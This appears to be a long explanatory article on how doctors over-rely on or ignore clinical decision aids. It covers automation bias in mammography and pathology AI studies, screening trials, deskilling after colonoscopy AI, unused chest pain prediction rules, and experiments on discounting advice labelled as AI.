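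A second explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who sees category 4 before forming an opinion may start looking for reasons to call the image a 4. Checking a suggested category properly also takes effort, because the radiologist has to read the mammogram as if there were no suggestion, which is the work the tool is supposed to lighten. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias could be a particular concern in screening because the work is repetitive and standardised. Reading times fell during the experiment, although practice alone could explain that.

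The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require, for example, a second group who saw wrong suggestions from the start and a third who had to commit to a category before seeing any advice.

The study has other limits. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions' error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The readers saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions on their own. Some of those images may have been hard to read, so the table can't show how many of the readers' errors were due to over-reliance. The very experienced group had only five members.

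### A real system that missed cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The system marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 women without cancer whose images it had marked.

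On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They reported fewer of these cancers with the AI because nothing on the screen pointed to them. Human-factors researchers call this an error of omission, whereas accepting a wrong BI-RADS category is an error of commission.

False marks had the opposite effect. Without AI, the readers correctly cleared 21% of the women whose images the system had wrongly marked, and with AI they cleared 39%. An editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), interprets this as experienced readers judging the false marks well. Another possible explanation is that many marks carried low scores, which readers might have taken as reassurance. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly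 flagged a normal mammogram without the AI, but only two did so with the AI's marks, which had scores of 35% and 10%. Readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms with the AI, as they would if it made them more reluctant to recall anyone.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. With the AI, readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers it had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This fits the idea that they searched less carefully, but such a small change can hardly explain a drop of 32 percentage points. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and decided they were harmless.

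AI can also direct radiologists' attention usefully. In a 2025 experiment reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI flags the right area, but it could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer elsewhere.

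Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against missed cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. An expert can look at a marked blood vessel and recognise a normal variant, but has no particular spot to check when the AI misses something.

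### Pathologists under time pressure

Another experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), measured how far experts moved towards the advice. First, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye because counting is slow, and they often disagree. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with estimates from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

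The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 judgements, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

Advice can reduce the average error and still cause more harmful switches than helpful ones. Suppose 22% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the expert estimates 16% and the AI estimates 36%. If the expert settles halfway, at 26%, the error shrinks from 6 points to 4, but the estimate is now wrongly above the threshold, and the sample goes to a test that may miss a mutation.

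Settling about halfway is roughly what the experts did. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model in which the final answer is a weighted sum of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

With the time limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues call the pull towards the AI an anchoring effect, but averaging two independent, equally good estimates is also rational. The experts still moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though less, which is stronger evidence of bias. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

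Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the time limit, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive, and a ten-second countdown only crudely imitates the pressure of a busy day in a laboratory.

The 7% cannot be compared directly with the figures from Dratsch and colleagues. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among cases where over-reliance was possible must have been higher. But some experts would have crossed the threshold without any AI. An expert who says 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

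### AI in a screening programme

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women attending ordinary screening either to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is normal in Sweden, or to have them read with AI. The software was Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It sorted examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

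Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were detected before the next round or within two years. These cancers would reveal a harmful automation bias, since a radiologist reassured by the AI would send the woman home and the tumour would show up later.

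| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its aim but did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

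Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 1.2 more per 1,000 were found in the AI group. Unless this difference is due to chance, the other group had similar cancers that did not come to light within two years. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

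Evidence from Britain is mostly retrospective. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an analysis of 115,973 past NHS scans in which replacing the second of two human readers with AI raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. When the two readers of a mammogram disagree, other readers may have to arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) included this step for 50,000 women, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 disputed cases, and found AI no worse than a second human within a 5% margin. Using AI as the second reader can limit automation bias, because the AI cannot sway a first radiologist who reads the images without seeing its result, although it may still influence the arbitrators.

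The NHS has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, called EDITH, which it expects to include nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will run for three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### How both findings can be true

The laboratory experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while a trial like MASAI measures the net effect over all cases, and the AI is right in most of them. The same behaviour can therefore produce a loss in one setting and a gain in the other, as a calculation with 1,000 cancers shows. For the cancers the AI misses, the calculation uses the sensitivities from Taib and colleagues, which are 71% for readers alone and 39% for readers with AI. For the cancers the AI flags, it uses invented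 figures of 75% for readers alone and 85% for readers with AI.

| | AI misses 10% of cancers | AI misses 35% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by readers alone | 746 | 736 |
| Found by readers with AI | 804 | 689 |

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, over-reliance makes radiologists miss 32 cancers they would otherwise have found, but correct flags help them find another 90. With these figures, the losses outweigh the gains once the AI misses more than about 24% of cancers. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, it had missed 14 of 40, or 35%. An experiment with so many AI errors can reveal the bias but is a poor guide to whether the AI does more good than harm.

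Each radiologist in the experiments also read alone, whereas in MASAI the AI sent the more suspicious examinations to two radiologists. Readers also behave differently when a test contains many cancers. In another experiment, breast radiologists found 81% of the cancers in such a set, while the original screening had found 61%. On a normal day, the readers studied by Taib and colleagues would therefore probably find less than the 71% they found without AI in the test, so wrong AI suggestions could make them miss fewer cancers that they would otherwise have found.

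How much AI helps may also depend on the reader, since generalists have more to gain from correct flags. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, notes that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues, the same journal published another in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

Automation bias may still have led radiologists in MASAI to miss some cancers that they would have found without the AI. The trial would still have had good results as long as the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss. Some of the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women could have been missed this way. To find out, radiologists without AI would have to read those women's screening mammograms, mixed with enough normal ones to resemble ordinary screening.

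Real systems make fewer errors, but that does not necessarily make the bias weaker in practice. A radiologist who has not seen the AI make a mistake for a year has less reason to stay alert than one who sees a mistake every week. Clauser's editorial warns that even experienced readers who are used to good performance might overlook a change in the system after a software update. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the editorial recommends regular local audits for this reason. MASAI tested one version of one system, so it cannot rule out this problem elsewhere.

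### Skill after routine use

Even if radiologists do well with AI, using it routinely might make them worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies where doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

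In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

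The study was observational, so the AI may not have been the cause. As Sánchez points out, the mix of patients could have changed, or detection could have varied with the season or already been declining. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same six months would have helped. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over many years.

A separate Norwegian study, begun in 2021, did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

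| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and three found them less often.

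The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in performance may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, because doctors used to prompts would be searching less actively without them. That would resemble the case of the radiologists who missed cancers the AI had not marked.

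There are other possible reasons for the difference. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for their skills to decline. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. It also ran long enough for the inexperienced doctors to improve through practice, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, which also found no decline in performance in colonoscopies done without AI.

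## Statistical rules for chest pain that doctors left unused

Radiologists in the mammography experiments followed wrong suggestions too readily, but emergency doctors had the opposite problem with chest pain. From the early 1980s, American emergency doctors could use tested rules to estimate whether a patient was having a heart attack, but few did so when it was optional. By then psychologists had been comparing experts with formulas for three decades, and the formulas had usually done at least as well.

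### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines clinical prediction as a person weighing up information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, and statistical prediction as combining the information with an explicit procedure such as an equation. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would do well at university or violate parole. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the experts' or better.

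Dawes, Faust and Meehl came to the same conclusion in 1989, when nearly 100 studies had compared experts with formulas. They argued that a fair comparison must give the expert and the formula the same information and test the formula on new cases. The best-known meta-analysis, by Grove and colleagues in 2000, covers 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

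In about half of the studies, formulas and experts therefore performed almost equally well. That is a good reason to use a formula if it can replace an expensive expert, but an emergency department needs a doctor anyway.

Formulas do well mainly because they are consistent. They give each finding the same weight every time, while a doctor may read the same test result differently at the end of a night shift or after a recent mistake. Suppose 10% of patients with identical recorded findings are having a heart attack. Someone who answers "no heart attack" for all of them is wrong 10% of the time. A doctor who picks out a tenth of them on hunches unrelated to the truth is wrong more often:

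0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The doctor can do better only by noticing something relevant that the records leave out. (The example counts both kinds of error equally, though in practice a missed heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.) Doctors also often don't learn what happened to the patients they sent home, so it is hard for them to correct how much weight they give each factor.

### The broken leg

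Meehl recognized that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the equation. The broken leg will keep him at home, and the equation doesn't account for it because broken legs are so rare.

Experts tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used intelligence test results to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A formula got 83% of new cases right, compared with 58% for experienced clinicians and 63% for inexperienced ones. When the clinicians could see the formula's result, the experienced group's score rose to 75% and the inexperienced group's to 68%. The experienced group would still have got 8 more cases right in every 100 by always accepting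 the formula's answer, so overruling it must have introduced more errors than it corrected.

Expertise can make people less willing to use a statistical rule. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cites a 1986 experiment in which people with more expertise relied less on a formula and performed worse.

Despite these results, an expert's opinion can still be useful when there is a formula. One of the first studies of chest pain rules found that the two worked best together.

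### Two rules for chest pain

In the 1990s, about 6 million people a year went to American emergency departments with symptoms that suggested acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina, which can lead to a heart attack. Doctors sent many of them to coronary care units, where staff monitor the heart continuously. Around half of the patients in these units turned out not to have ischaemia.

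Lee Goldman and colleagues described one rule in *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982). Their program repeatedly split patients into groups by whichever question best separated those with heart attacks from the rest. It used data from 482 patients to produce a flow chart with nine clinical factors. The chart did as well as the doctors on 468 patients at another hospital. A system that combined the chart with the doctors' judgements detected as many heart attacks as the doctors had and raised specificity from 67% to 77%, so 23 of every 100 patients without a heart attack would have been admitted instead of 33. But this system combined the two in a fixed way, so doctors did not decide when to overrule the chart.

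The first step in a later version of the Goldman rule is to check whether the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows certain changes, not known to be old, in at least two leads. According to Skyscape, the rule sorts patients into 14 groups with heart attack rates from 1% to 75%. It recommends coronary care if the probability of a heart attack is 7% or more, according to Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for Evaluating Patients with Chest Pain in the Emergency Department*. At that threshold, a hospital makes about 13 unnecessary admissions for each heart attack it detects.

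Goldman's team tested this version on 4,770 patients at six hospitals and published the results in 1988. The rule identified 88.0% of heart attacks, compared with 87.8% for the doctors. It correctly kept 74% of the other patients out of coronary care, compared with 71% for the doctors. Following the rule alone would have cut unnecessary coronary care admissions by 11.5%.

The other main rule was the predictive instrument of Pozen and colleagues, a logistic regression like one of the pneumonia models. It estimates the probability of acute ischaemia from seven items. Four concern symptoms and history, such as a previous heart attack or use of nitroglycerine for chest pain, and three concern the ECG (Medical Algorithms' *Revised Instrument of Pozen et al* lists all seven).

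In 1984 Pozen and colleagues published a trial with 2,320 patients at six New England hospitals. During some periods a research assistant worked out the probability of ischaemia on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor, who could use or ignore it. Among patients who turned out not to have ischaemia, coronary care admissions fell by 30%. They estimated that national use could prevent more than 250,000 unnecessary admissions a year.

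Neither rule has the problem that made the pneumonia models dangerous. Each predicts whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack on arrival, and where doctors then send the patient cannot change that.

### When doctors were free to ignore them

The first test without a large research team took place at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, replaced the calculator with a one-page worksheet. For the first five months, doctors or nurses enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients in a randomised study, in which half of the worksheets included the table for calculating the probability. Corey and Merenstein then dropped the consent form and the randomisation, left worksheets in a dispenser and told doctors to use them as they saw fit. The calculation took 30 to 60 seconds. Doctors used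 it for 2 of the next 71 eligible patients, or 2.8%.

Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. None thought it gave them any new information, and none wanted to keep it. Only one said the time it took was a problem.

In Boston, Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors risk estimates and recommendations so that they did not have to work them out themselves. Over six cycles, the study alternated five-week periods with this information and five-week periods without it. Doctors received it on flowsheets and stickers, first in the emergency department and then each morning for patients in hospital. It made no detectable difference among 1,921 patients. Doctors admitted 52% of patients when they had the information and 51% when they did not, and sent 10% to coronary care in both cases. Average stays were 4.9 days in both, and costs were similar.

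A count of how often doctors consult a rule can miss some of its influence. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial at a 100-bed rural hospital, where trainee doctors had cards with the Pozen instrument's probabilities in alternate weeks. The cards had no effect, but coronary care use had already dropped steeply at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the instrument. The odds ratio was 0.165, so if half of the patients had gone to coronary care before the talk, about 14% would have gone after it. During the trial, the trainees' decisions were as accurate as the instrument at its best, whether or not they looked at the cards.

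The doctors may have learned from the talk which findings to focus on. The drop came from a before-and-after comparison at one small hospital, so something else may have contributed. Still, a doctor who no longer looks at a rule because they have learned it is not relying on it too little.

The largest trial removed the extra step altogether. In *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), which covers 10,689 patients at ten hospitals, the ECG machine automatically printed the probability from a successor to Pozen's instrument on some patients' recordings. The clearest benefit was for patients without ischaemia who saw a trainee working without supervision:

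| Where the trainee sent them | Without the probability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| Ward with heart monitoring | 39% | 31% |
| Home | 45% | 56% |

The effect on patients without ischaemia was smaller in hospitals with plenty of coronary care beds. Their coronary care admissions fell from 15% to 12%, which may have been due to chance. Subgroup results like these deserve some caution, but it makes sense that the least experienced doctors would gain most.

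### Reasons other than dislike

Doctors also ignore advice that does not come from an algorithm, so algorithm aversion may not fully explain why they left these rules unused. In *Failure of a Chest Pain Clinical Policy to Modify Physician Evaluation*, Lewis, Lasater and Ruoff (1995) compared patient records from 12 emergency departments before and after the American College of Emergency Physicians issued a written policy on chest pain. They found that the policy did not change what doctors did.

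Doctors also leave rules unused because applying them takes extra work. A doctor has to remember that a rule exists, find it and enter the findings, and there are now many rules for different conditions. *CDR-Agent* (2025) proposes using a language model to choose the right rule for a patient and apply it. But extra work cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors in Boston received the estimates without calculating anything and still managed patients in the same way.

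The doctors in Pittsburgh thought they learned nothing new from the instrument, and its benefits were hard to see. Corey and Merenstein calculate that the 30% reduction in the New England trial meant a different decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. A doctor who sees two such patients per shift would change one decision every eight shifts, and might never find out whether the change was right. Over a year, a large hospital could avoid many unnecessary admissions without any of its doctors noticing that the instrument had helped.

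The Pittsburgh doctors pointed out that the instrument could give a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack the same probability as one with an old right bundle branch block, an electrical fault in the heart that may be harmless. After seeing such an obvious error, they trusted the instrument less with later patients too. This resembles algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues found makes people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But the instrument did have a real flaw with one type of patient, so a doctor with calibrated trust would have relied on it less for patients with bundle branch block and kept using it for others.

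Doctors may also care more about not missing a single heart attack than about avoiding many unnecessary admissions. None of the Goldman rule's 14 groups had a heart attack rate of zero. If a doctor sends home 100 patients from a group with a 1% rate, one of them will probably be having a heart attack, and the doctor may expect to be blamed for it. An unnecessary night in coronary care costs the hospital money but rarely gets anyone into trouble.

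Qamar, McPherson and colleagues (1999), in *The Goldman algorithm revisited*, note that hospitals had not widely adopted such rules a decade after Goldman's was validated. They applied Goldman's rule to 200 patients whom doctors had admitted to coronary care with a suspected heart attack. It flagged 167, including all 137 who were having one, so following it would have avoided 33 admissions, or 16.5%. This shows what the rule can add after doctors have selected the patients, which is an easier task than sorting everyone with chest pain. Doctors had given another 762 patients with chest pain a different diagnosis, but 27 of them had a heart attack. The rule flagged 23 of those 27, so following it would have sent them to coronary care too, along with any false alarms from the same group.

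### A score that hospitals did adopt

The HEART score, which Dutch doctors introduced in 2008, has been much more successful. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG, age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk. For example, a 50-year-old smoker with a moderately suspicious history, a normal ECG and normal troponin gets 1 point each for age, risk factors and history, for a total of 3. Many emergency departments use the score, and the 2021 American chest pain guideline includes a pathway based on it.

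There are several likely reasons for this. A doctor can add up the points without a calculator, and the total helps in deciding who can safely go home. The troponin test makes a low score more reassuring than a low-risk result from the older rules. The points for history depend on how suspicious the doctor finds the patient's account, so the score includes the doctor's judgement rather than replacing it. A doctor who follows a guideline may also feel better protected if something goes wrong.

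Even when doctors adopt a score, they may not act on it. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017) introduced HEART at nine Dutch hospitals in a randomised order and followed 3,648 patients. The score was safe, but it did not significantly increase early discharges. Doctors hesitated to send low-risk patients home or to skip further tests. An audit that checked only whether doctors had recorded a score would not have detected this hesitation.

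### An accurate AI that doctors stopped opening

A recent trial suggests that the practical obstacles persist even with better technology. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week test of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

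Doctors also used the system less as each shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue for the drop in use during a shift. This is plausible, but later hours may also be busier, and by then a doctor may be finishing work on patients whose main decisions are already made. The decline over the four weeks could have a different cause, such as fading novelty or a growing sense that the system rarely helped. Dislike of algorithms alone would not explain why the same doctor used the system less at the end of a shift than at the beginning. The odds of using it were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors seem to have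 chosen the tasks where they expected it to help.

The 99% figure does not show that doctors lost much by closing the program, because an appropriate output may only repeat what the doctor was about to do. That was the complaint in Pittsburgh 40 years earlier. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster in the unit with the system, but the difference could have been due to chance. To measure under-reliance, the researchers would have needed to know how often the system was right when the doctor was wrong.

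*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare, similarly lists workflow disruption and alert fatigue, along with lack of trust, as reasons for the poor uptake of AI.

### The case for resistance

Some of the doctors who ignored the chest pain rules had good reasons. In the 1988 test, the Goldman rule caught almost exactly the same share of heart attacks as the doctors did, and its specificity was only three percentage points higher. The Pittsburgh study also gave doctors little reason to change their minds. In intermediate care, where the hospital sent less serious cases, the share of suspected ischaemia diagnoses that proved wrong fell from 71% to zero with the instrument, but there were only 16 patients. In coronary care, that share rose from 18% to 45%, possibly by chance. Corey and Merenstein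 themselves did not claim an overall benefit.

Doctors also had reason to worry about safety. In a letter about the New England trial, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), an emergency doctor expressed "some discomfort" that the rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% without the instrument and 3.3% with it. The difference could easily have been chance, and the trial was too small to settle the question. If the difference was real, the instrument would have led to up to 8 more missed cases per 1,000 patients and about 60 fewer unnecessary admissions. The Goldman rule in effect weights a missed heart attack 13 times as heavily as an unnecessary admission, and by that standard the extra missed cases could have cancelled out the benefit. Stronger reassurance came only in 1998, from the trial with 10,689 patients. In that trial, 96% of those with a heart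 attack or unstable angina went to a suitable unit, with or without the printed probability.

Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition almost by definition in Meehl's comparisons. These comparisons involve a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and they judge predictions only on average. An emergency doctor has to consider more than they measure. Chest pain can come from a clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta, and a low probability of a heart attack does not rule these out. The doctor may also have to consider that a low-risk patient lives alone, far from a hospital.

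This is a good reason not to let a rule decide who goes home, but it doesn't show that doctors can estimate the risk of a heart attack better without one. Formulas do well at this kind of prediction because the outcome is clear for each patient and the relevant findings are mostly easy to record. A doctor could take the probability from the rule and still keep a patient in hospital for another reason. The gain would probably be small for an experienced doctor, but it could be larger for an unsupervised trainee, as it was in the 1998 trial.

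## Specialists who discount advice labelled as AI

The doctors who did not use the chest pain rules had several possible reasons, and it is hard to tell whether a dislike of algorithms was one of them. An experiment can isolate that dislike by giving doctors identical advice and changing only the source label, the description of who or what produced the advice.

### The same advice under two labels

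*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed eight patients online. For each patient, they saw an X-ray, a short history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis.

Human experts had prepared all the advice. The researchers told some doctors that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts in the field. Each doctor saw only one label, because someone who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their general opinion of AI. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for the other two.

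For each patient, the doctors answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. They then accepted the suggested diagnosis or gave their own.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher they rated "human" advice | 0.53 points | 0.22 points (possibly chance) |
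| Drop in accuracy when the advice was wrong | 40 percentage points | 38 percentage points |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

Only the radiologists rated the advice clearly lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on accuracy in either group. Radiologists who thought less of CHEST-AI still followed its wrong advice about as often as they followed Dr Johnson's.

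The figures in the table imply that radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and accepted about 90% of the correct ones. The other doctors, who were less specialised, rejected about 38% of the wrong diagnoses and accepted about 75% of the correct ones, and they would have scored higher by accepting all the advice.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. Another explanation is that two of the four questions asked about the source of the advice rather than the diagnosis. A radiologist might prefer to consult a colleague, who can discuss the case, without thinking the AI's diagnosis any less likely to be right.

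The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of reliance. No doctor read the X-rays without advice, so nobody knows how many of the errors they would have made anyway. The gap in accuracy was especially large for two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if their own alternative was wrong, so true accuracy may have been lower. Each doctor was given only two wrong diagnoses as advice, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label on behaviour. Most of the participants were under 35, and their decisions affected no real patients.

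### A follow-up with no wrong advice

The aversion did not reappear when most of the same team repeated the experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same X-rays and labels, but all of the advice was correct. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the abnormality.

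Radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher when it had the AI label, and the other doctors rated it 0.04 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when they thought an AI had given the advice. The researchers suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to examine an image differently from a person, which would make its agreement more reassuring.

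The researchers first considered whether the new participants simply liked AI more or knew more about it, but the two groups' answers to questions about this were similar. A second possibility is that the doctors in the first experiment lost some respect for the AI because they saw it make mistakes. To examine this, the researchers compared ratings from the two experiments for advice that was correct and had no arrows:

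| Source label | First experiment, with some wrong advice | Follow-up, with only correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Human | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Wrong advice about some patients seems to have lowered the AI's ratings even for patients where its advice was right, while the same mistakes did not seem to lower Dr Johnson's ratings. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing two groups of doctors recruited about two years apart. The doctors also had to spot the errors themselves. A better test would randomly assign doctors to see errors or no errors under each label in a single experiment.

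The follow-up can't show whether the doctors' trust was appropriate, since anyone who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score.

### What happens after an algorithm errs

Research outside medicine supports the idea that errors damage trust in algorithms more than trust in people. In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people predicted how successful business students would be. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. The first three groups also saw the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

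The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they had. Their average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own errors had much less effect on their confidence in themselves.

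Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it would get only about 6. Those who had watched the model expected 15, which was closer but still too high. Their mistake was then choosing a human who would get only about 2 right. If a hospital introduces an AI as nearly infallible, doctors may be similarly disappointed by a system that is still more accurate than they are.

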